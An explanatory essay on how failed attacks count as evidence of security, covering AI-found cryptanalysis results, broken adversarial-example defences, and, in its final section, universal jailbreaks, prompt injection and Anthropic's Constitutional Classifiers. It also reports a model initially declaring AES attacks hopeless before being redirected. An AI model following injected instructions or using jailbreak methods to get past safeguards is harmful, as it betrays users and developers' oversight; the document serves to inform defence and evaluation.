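The table doesn't show that age predicts survival, even though its two oldest unbroken systems have lasted longer than any that broke. All seven systems are famous, and the count of years keeps growing only for the unbroken ones. NIST's competition for quantum-resistant codes is a fairer test, because NIST fixed the list of 69 candidates in December 2017. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein later checked what had happened to all of them. During the first round, which lasted about 13 months, attackers showed that 21 fell short of the required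 security. Twelve of the other 48 had failed by the end of 2022.

The failure rate was about 28% a year at first and 7% a year afterwards, so candidates that survived the first year were less likely to be broken in any later year. This is probably because the weakest candidates were broken first, just as the easy problems on a list of conjectures are solved first. But 7% a year is still far too high for a code that has to protect medical records for decades. SIKE was one of the 48.

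### HAWK and AES in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two results that its model Claude Mythos Preview had obtained, each for about $100,000 in computing. The first concerned HAWK, another proposed signature scheme, which had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in another NIST competition. After about 60 hours of work, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. Anthropic estimates that this reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but a HAWK key would have to be twice as long to give the security its designers had claimed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk.

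Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry would permit an attack, but the failed reviews left open whether anyone could find one. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. The model nearly repeated the reviewers' mistake when one of its copies rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another copy later made it work.

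The second result was a faster attack on seven rounds of AES. It improves on the best previous attacks, from 2013, by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe at a billion messages a second. The attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

At first the model did little work on the problem. It described AES as the most studied cipher in existence and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". This inference from repeated failure was partly right, since a simple search did find nothing. The researcher told the model to look for new ideas instead and not to switch to another cipher, and the improved attack came within days. Like the two amateurs who got more from GPT-5.2 by making problems sound easier, the researcher had to overcome the model's initial expectation of failure.

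The same model spent about the same amount on both targets, so the results can be compared. HAWK, which had been reviewed for two years, lost half its effective key length, while AES, which had been attacked for 25 years, lost a little of the margin on a weakened version. This fits the view that surviving long scrutiny is good evidence of strength.

Another explanation, from Green, is that ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit. Public-key systems need a problem with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key, and people have found only a handful. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older problems, such as the one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

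One of Anthropic's preliminary results helps separate the two explanations. LEA is a cipher of the same general type as AES, but far fewer people have studied it. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed about 2^86 steps, and the model found an attack on the same number of rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Since LEA has no hidden shortcut either, lack of scrutiny probably explains part of the difference, though one cipher is weak evidence.

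### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October, AI systems refuted a hardness assumption that theorists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition involves up to three variables, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

Trying every choice in a 3-SAT problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that an algorithm from 1985 cut this to roughly 1.618^n, or about 8 × 10^20 for 100 variables. By 2019 researchers had lowered the base to about 1.31, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that there is some fixed c greater than 0 such that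 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is dated 25 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction multiplying n eventually drops below any fixed positive c as n grows, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore an unknown constant, the fraction is 1 at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to one half until there are about 10^77. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every choice only above 10^10,000 variables.

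So nobody can use either algorithm to solve a real problem faster. Fortnow also explains that the method gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as planning the shortest tour, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least this long". Those problems may still take that long, but the theorems no longer give a reason to think so.

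Decades of work on 3-SAT algorithms never got below exponential time, even though a slow algorithm of a different kind existed all along. This concerned cryptographers more directly because researchers have since used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on some of the problems behind quantum-resistant codes, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Refuting one assumption can therefore weaken others that look separate from it.

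### Was Aaronson's update reasonable?

Aaronson's two changes of confidence about P versus NP, described earlier, imply these Bayes factors in favour of P ≠ NP.

| Event | Odds before | Odds after | Bayes factor for P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | 97 to 3, or 32.3 | 95 to 5, or 19 | 0.59 |
| VP ≠ VNP proved | 19 | 96 to 4, or 24 | 1.26 |

If P equals NP, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists, so the hypothesis has to be false. If P differs from NP, the hypothesis could have been true or false. Suppose for now that the refutation was equally easy to find in either case. The Bayes factor is then the probability that the hypothesis was false, assuming P ≠ NP. Aaronson's 0.59 would mean he had put this probability at 59%, which seems high for an assumption that so many theorists built on. Someone who had put it at 20% should have lowered their confidence that P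 ≠ NP from 97% to 87%.

The small drop is easier to defend because the 3-SAT algorithm that the AI systems found barely beats exponential time. If P = NP, vastly better algorithms exist, and a powerful search might have found one of those. For someone who started at 20%, a factor of 0.59 requires this discovery to be about three times likelier if P ≠ NP and the hypothesis is false than if P = NP, which is a guess but not an absurd one.

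The increase works the other way round. Peter Bürgisser showed long ago that VP ≠ VNP follows from a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and Anthropic's models had proved that hypothesis a few days earlier. So people who believed P ≠ NP already expected VP ≠ VNP. A factor of 1.26 means Aaronson thought VP ≠ VNP was about 79% likely even if P = NP. This also seems reasonable, since algebraic circuits can do much less than ordinary programs.

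These figures are less precise than they look. If Aaronson was rounding to the nearest percentage point, the first factor could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.77 and the second from 1.0 to 1.6. He gave the numbers in a blog post answering a friend's question, and they would be a poor basis for anything that needs more accuracy.

### False alarms, then a real attack on lattices

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Learning with errors is closely related to finding the grid point nearest to a given position. NIST's main quantum-resistant standards rely on problems of this kind.

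People have announced quantum attacks on lattice cryptography that turned out not to work. Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) covered one that April and quoted a warning that earlier claims had been wrong or had worked only in special cases. Within about a week, readers found an error that the author couldn't fix. Daniel Simon announced another attack in July 2026. By 15 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers had proved that the algorithm itself couldn't work, so a better analysis wouldn't fix it.

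On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with a quantum attack that works, at least in theory, although the record up to August might have suggested that such claims always fail. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "an internal research Claude model" discovered the results.

The attack applies to *structured* lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern. NIST's standards use this pattern because it makes keys shorter and computation faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the pattern. Those attacks couldn't exploit a weakness in the pattern, so their failure was little evidence that it was safe.

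For a lattice whose repeating blocks have size n, the new algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps if the number of blocks stays fixed. For large n, that is far fewer than an exponential number such as 2^n. When n is about a million, it is about 2^400 steps with a base-2 logarithm, compared with 2^1,000,000. But the formula leaves out constants, which are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two NIST standards. The attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but those standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security.

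The group therefore advises people to keep adopting the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can. It expects improved versions of the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they will ever threaten keys of practical size.

Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern. The group regards this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that an unstructured system has a flaw within reach. If the model had a 30% chance of finding it, the failure should lower that estimate to 3.6%. If the model had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to 4.8%. The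 group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each. An outsider would need that information to choose between those figures.

### The December statements

On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes. In its guidance, the NSA told them to remove several widely used methods, but didn't describe any of those methods as broken or weakened.

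Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the codes, so they have existed as long as the codes have. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

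The companies didn't name the affected codes, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also gave no figures for how much easier an attack has become, so an outsider can't tell whether the change resembles the one for HAWK or the one for AES, where an attack became slightly easier but remained infeasible.

The public record of failed attacks is now misleading for the affected codes, as it was for the Vigenère cipher when Carroll called it unbreakable. This time outsiders know that the record is incomplete, but not which codes are affected, so they have some reason to trust every older public-key system a little less. Waiting for details could be risky, because the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

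### More testing, or a different kind of test

The joint statement defends this research because "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". It cites Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should welcome results like the lattice papers, because confidence in a code should come from rigorous attacks rather than from an absence of attacks. It also argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

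People on the other side agree that codes need testing, but they give much less credit to the tests so far because almost all the recorded attackers had similar training. Suppose a code has a 10% chance of containing a realistically exploitable flaw. Suppose also that half of such flaws are of a kind that human experts would have found by now with 80% probability, and the other half need combinations of ideas that human experts never try. After decades without a break, the chance of a flaw has fallen only to about 6%. Five-sixths of that remaining risk comes from flaws of the second kind, which more decades of the same attacks would never find.

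Nobody knows the real proportions. HAWK and SIKE both fell to tools that already existed, which suggests that the second kind is common in young public-key systems. The seven-round attack on AES suggests that a heavily studied cipher can hold up well against at least one strong model. But that model is several months old, and the companies used newer ones to find the weaknesses announced in December.

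Both sides would therefore want AI systems to attack the codes in use, and want the results published, including the failures. Anthropic and academic partners have built a benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, that makes it easier for others to run such tests. However, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report that the Trump administration asked the leading AI companies to pause this work, partly from fear that China could steal it. Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused it. While the pause lasts, another year without a published break will be weaker evidence of security than if the companies had kept trying.

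In the meantime, the review group recommends hybrids, which combine two codes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each code has a 5% chance of being broken and the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1 in 400. The attacks that grew out of the 3-SAT result are a reason to expect a somewhat higher risk.

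## Adversarial examples: defences that failed under attack

Since 2013, researchers have published many defences to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and attackers have broken nearly all of the ones they examined closely. Cryptographers, by contrast, come to trust a code because skilled attackers keep failing to break it.

### What a defence has to withstand

CIFAR-10 is a standard test for programs that recognise images. Its photographs fall into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and they are tiny. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a classifier f gives a photograph x its correct label, y. An adversarial example is a slightly altered photograph, x + δ, for which

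f(x + δ) ≠ y, and every number in δ lies between −ε and ε

On this test ε is usually 8, a change that most people wouldn't notice. Other definitions limit how many pixels the attacker may alter, or the overall size of the change.

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test photographs that it labels correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can test every change, because each of the 3,072 numbers that make up a photograph can take up to 17 values, which gives about 10^3,780 allowed versions. A defence that handles all but one of them still fails if the attacker finds that one. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper limit on robust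 accuracy, because somebody may find a stronger attack later.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and they succeeded with every image and every network they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich. Another network still read about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after far smaller changes chosen to fool it. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different examples, so an attacker can often prepare an attack without having the target network.

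An attacker who does have a copy of the network can use a simple procedure.

1. Work out, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the network's error. This list of slopes is the *gradient*, and the calculation that trains the network also supplies it.
2. Move every number a small step in the direction that increases the error.
3. If any number has moved by more than 8 in total, bring it back to the limit.
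4. Repeat, anywhere from ten to ten thousand times.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes do so much damage because networks behave roughly like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 numbers, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every number changes by 8, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 440. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the total moves by 24,576, about 55 times as far.

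### Thirty broken defences

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to label altered images correctly and were trying only to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detection schemes in the first seven papers that proposed this. One scheme trained the network to put altered images into a separate class. On handwritten digits it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then used an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It succeeded every time, and the changes to the images only had to be about 10% larger.

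Combining several weak defences didn't help much either, according to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017).

In 2022 Florian Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier in principle than classifying them correctly, even though a classifier with a detector may decline to answer. Suppose a detector accepts every unaltered photograph and never accepts a wrong answer after a change of up to 8. If an attacker alters a photograph by up to 4, the defender can search for any version within 4 of the altered one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is such a version. Whatever it finds is within 8 of the original, so its label is right. The detector and the search together form a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4, although the search could take far too long to be practical.

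The next large test was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year, excluding those that came with a proof. Attackers use the model's gradient to find small changes to an input that make the model misclassify it. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, which made these changes harder to find but did not remove them.

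Athalye and colleagues got around defences that obscured the slopes attackers rely on. Some of these defences first cleaned up each image with a step that has no usable slope. Since the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can calculate slopes as if the step did nothing. Other defences altered the image at random, and for these the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws. These methods broke six defences completely and one partly. The remaining two used adversarial training, which is training the network on adversarial examples.

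After that, researchers tested their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one with existing tools, reducing accuracy under attack far below the published figure. The defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

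One of the thirteen defences kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the image made its outputs change abruptly. An attacker can smooth out these abrupt changes by averaging the results from many nearby images. This attack reduced one defended network's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

The three studies broke 30 of 32 defences, counting the partial break. They chose their targets by rules that didn't depend on the outcome, such as taking the first seven papers or everything of one type at one conference. That makes 30 of 32 a fair base rate, so readers should expect a new, unproved defence of this kind to fail when outsiders attack it.

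The thirty failures are weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable than they seem, because those defences had passed tests that were too easy. Suppose that if the problem is solvable, ten out of every 1,000 ideas work. A weak test passes those ten and a fifth of the other 990, so researchers publish about 208 defences, of which only about 5% work. Thirty failures are then not very surprising, and an observer who started with a 10% belief that the problem was unsolvable should move to about 33%. If the test had passed only 1% of the bad ideas, about half of the published defences would have worked, and thirty failures would have made the observer almost certain that the problem was unsolvable.

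Even 33% is too high, because it is calculated as if the thirty defences were independent. The seven from 2018 shared one weakness, so in the earlier model of teams with a shared approach they count as little more than one attempt. The thirteen from 2020 should count for more, because Tramèr and colleagues picked only one defence for each underlying idea and no single attack worked on all of them, though the researchers later found that some failed in similar ways.

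Weak tests also hold back research, an effect the calculation leaves out. A team that wrongly believes its defence works has no reason to keep improving it, so some of those years of research were never spent on the real difficulty.

### What has improved

Adversarial training is the one approach that survived the 2018 study. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst error that an attacker can cause:

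choose θ to minimise the average, over training images, of the largest error that any allowed δ produces

In adversarial training, the computer alters each training image to make the current network misclassify it, adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly, and repeats this many millions of times. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

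RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks results on CIFAR-10 when pixel values can change by up to 8 out of 255. It scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if somebody finds a stronger attack. The table lists the best model for each year with a new record.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
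| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Both columns rose together, so defenders didn't gain robustness simply by giving up ordinary accuracy. But the gains shrank, from about 15 points between 2018 and 2019 to less than 8 between 2020 and 2024.

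A network trained on one kind of change to an image may still be vulnerable to others. Athalye and colleagues point out that training only on changes capped per pixel gives limited protection against changes whose size is measured in other ways.

A **certified defence** comes with a proof that no allowed change to a particular photograph alters the network's answer, including changes nobody has thought of. One way to get a proof is to follow ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the allowed changes let a vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "cat" at the end of the network is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can stop the network from answering "cat".

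The ranges tend to grow wider than necessary from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify photographs that are safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that certified accuracy can therefore never exceed accuracy under attack. Its experiments use networks with only seven layers. The provably robust model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.2% and scores 32.6% under attack, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. But it labels only 45% of unaltered photographs correctly. Nobody knows how much of the other model's 73.7% score would survive a perfect attacker.

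### How much computing would it take?

The 2024 record came from a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more of the same would solve the problem. They trained hundreds of models and fitted the results to an equation of this form:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

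N is the size of the network and D is the amount of training data. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E stays constant.

By this equation, matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The record-holding model took a little over 10^21, which the same chips could do in a couple of minutes. If the estimate is right, the problem is fundamentally hard for this method.

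An extrapolation across nine powers of ten may be unreliable, though, and it assumes that nobody improves the method. The estimate that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years made the same assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues did improve the method, beating the previous record-holder with a model less than a third the size and the same amount of computing.

They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. To see why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best model. The team judged that 727 of these no longer showed what the label said. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In others, it had turned one animal into a fairly convincing picture of another, and most people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other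 altered photographs correctly, their average score on the whole test would be about 90.5%.

A perfect score on this test is probably impossible because some of the "correct" answers are wrong. When the team removed the 727 photographs, their model's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human score rose to 96.5%. That estimate comes from only three people, all involved in the research, but the gap between models and people is much too large for that to explain.

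### Theorems about robust classifiers

Several theorems might explain why the gap persists. Each depends on assumptions that may not fit real photographs.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial examples are unavoidable if the images in a class are sufficiently spread out over the space of possible images. A row of 10,000 coin tosses illustrates the argument. Suppose a rule sorts all possible rows into two equal classes, such as "fewer than 5,000 heads" and "5,000 or more". The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so turning over at most about 100 coins, or 1% of them, is usually enough to switch the class. A theorem in geometry implies that no other rule for splitting the rows in half is appreciably harder to defeat this way.

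The conclusion doesn't hold if the rows that actually occur are special. If every real row had either 2,000 or 8,000 heads, a sensible rule would still classify it correctly after someone turned over almost 3,000 coins. Photographs seem to be special in this way, since random pixels practically never look like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent directions, out of a possible 3,072. The theorem is true, but it probably doesn't rule out a robust classifier for photographs.

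Also in 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described data in which robustness and accuracy conflict. One clue gives the right label 95% of the time. Many other clues are each only slightly better than a guess, but a classifier that combines them is almost always right. An attacker who can shift every clue a little can reverse all the weak ones at once. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier's accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary data. If it is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, it can be right on at most 19% under attack.

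Networks do seem to use weak clues of this kind. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. The labels made no sense to people, yet the new network did much better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

The theorem shows whether better clues exist only for its own invented data. On the leaderboard, accuracy with and without attack rose together, so the conflict between them is at least less strict than in the theorem's example. But *VanillaBench* (2026) compared leaderboard models with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the leaderboard models were still substantially less accurate when not under attack.

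In a third result, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a network needs roughly n adjustable numbers to fit n noisy examples, but roughly n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is how many numbers describe each example. Smoothness matters because it keeps small changes in the input from changing the output much. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n × d is about 154 million.

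That is not a large network in 2026, and the top models are already around that size. Size probably wasn't the main obstacle, because a model with 79 million adjustable numbers beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem sets a minimum size for a robust network but doesn't guarantee that a network above the minimum will be robust.

Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn had proposed the most worrying explanation in 2018. They constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a very broad type can find it. The type covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, as nearly all practical methods do. A non-robust classifier for the same task is easy to learn. In the terms used here, robustness on that task is possible but fundamentally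 hard.

Nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles this artificial task. If it does, that might explain the estimate of 10^30 operations, but we would get much the same estimate if networks were learning inefficiently, in a way that somebody will eventually improve.

Salvatore and colleagues give the second kind of explanation. They collected images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including many that look like pure noise to a person. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, so any picture of a dog, for example, lies close to an image that the network would classify as a cat. In a larger network that matches images with text, the images that matched a meaningless string of letters varied in as many directions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

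Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, as the explanation predicts. But the causation could run the other way, because a network that resists attacks must leave a margin around each class, and that alone might reduce the dimension. Even the most robust networks had classes with far more dimensions than real photographs have, which suggests that adversarial training has only partly corrected what the networks learn.

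### Does human vision prove that a solution exists?

Photographs altered to make a model misclassify them usually look normal to people. One argument that the problem is solvable is that human brains already cope with such changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the gap in robustness between people and machines as "astonishingly large", even on tasks where machines are normally more accurate.

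The comparison with human vision isn't quite fair, because attackers use a particular network's gradient to design changes that fool it. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's brain, so nobody has run the equivalent attack on human vision. Many defences, including the detector that caught 98.5% of attacks, also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

Several experiments suggest that human vision has weaknesses of its own. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. A later group led by Vijay Veerabadran gave people as long as they liked. When asked which of two altered images looked more like a cat, people picked the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

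Those effects were small, but a 2023 experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues found much stronger ones. They used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that could alter which object people thought they saw, even when people had time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues' "invalid" photographs are probably another example. As networks become more robust, the changes that fool them start to fool people too, as we should expect if the networks are becoming more like human vision. It also means an attack designed for a brain might work considerably better than any of these.

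Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can recognise objects well and withstand nearly all the changes that defeat today's networks. It remains open whether any system can withstand every small change designed specifically to fool it.

Human vision also casts some doubt on the estimate of 10^30 operations. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to do what a human brain does. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, a million times fewer than the estimate for adversarial training. This leaves out evolution's contribution, which nobody knows how to count. But if a brain reaches human-level robustness with so little computation, the problem is more likely to be beyond current methods than fundamentally hard.

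### How researchers see the field now

Some of the people who broke the early defences have become more pessimistic. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argued in *Position* that problems in this field were becoming harder to define, solve and evaluate. When the paper appeared at ICML in 2026, its title said that research on language models "Is Not Making Any Progress".

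Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. Yet researchers agreed on what counted as a wrong answer and how large a change could be, and attackers could use the gradient to search for the worst case. Researchers studying attacks on language models, such as jailbreaks, usually have none of these advantages. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope with vaguer ones.

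The paper also presents the opposing case, that researchers chose small changes to pixels as a convenient stand-in and a real attacker has no reason to obey the limit of 8. On this view, the field looks worse than it did because it has moved on to the problems that matter. Others reply that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones.

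Progress on the toy problem weakens their argument for pessimism. The rise from 44.0% to 73.7% on a fixed test is substantial, and it came mostly from one method. The lack of a new record since 2024 is harder to interpret. *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list, all published from 2018 to 2024. Many researchers had turned to language models by then, so two years without a record may mostly reflect less work on the problem.

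In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a robust accuracy of 76.6% from a network that includes randomness and uses no adversarial training. This figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because the test for randomised networks averages over repeated runs (twenty here). The best earlier result the paper cites for such a network is 71.3%.

If the result holds up, it will matter more than its three-point lead suggests, because almost all earlier progress depended on adversarial training. But several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 relied on randomness, like this one. In 2024 another team added a component to the leaderboard's best model and scored 75.3%, apparently a new record. An attack adapted to that component then lowered the score to 73.1%.

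## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

A language model accepts almost any text, and people often disagree about whether its answer is harmful, so attacks and defences are harder to score than they are for image classifiers.

A jailbreak may work on only one of the requests a developer trained its model to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In *prompt injection*, an attacker targets the model's user by hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows those instructions instead of doing what the user asked.

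### Every system broken, some more slowly

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tries to get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, often in partnership with their developers. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. When giving forbidden information, the jailbroken models were about as accurate as similar models with no safeguards.

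The institute compared how long it took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, into answering requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute warns that progress can look fast or slow depending on the systems and subjects measured. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, put the figure at five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

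More capable models were hardly any safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute thinks most of the variation comes from how much effort developers put into their defences. If so, the short times outside biology partly reflect neglect, as with the Erdős problems that stayed open because nobody had tried them.

Testers kept finding jailbreaks in 2026, at least for cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites the system card, OpenAI's published safety document, for the next model. According to the card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and OpenAI then blocked the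 ones it had been shown. In February, UK AISI also announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As with image classifiers, adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that looked strong.

An outsider would probably need longer than these testers. In an earlier round of tests, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, let it see the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off some protections so that it could test others separately. But the institute's team is small, and thousands of people may try to break a popular model.

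### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The gains on biological misuse came after developers added layers of protection around the model. One of these is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use additional language models to classify text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build them.

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't.
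2. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes many harmless and harmful questions and answers based on the list.
3. Software rewrites these in other languages and styles to add variety.
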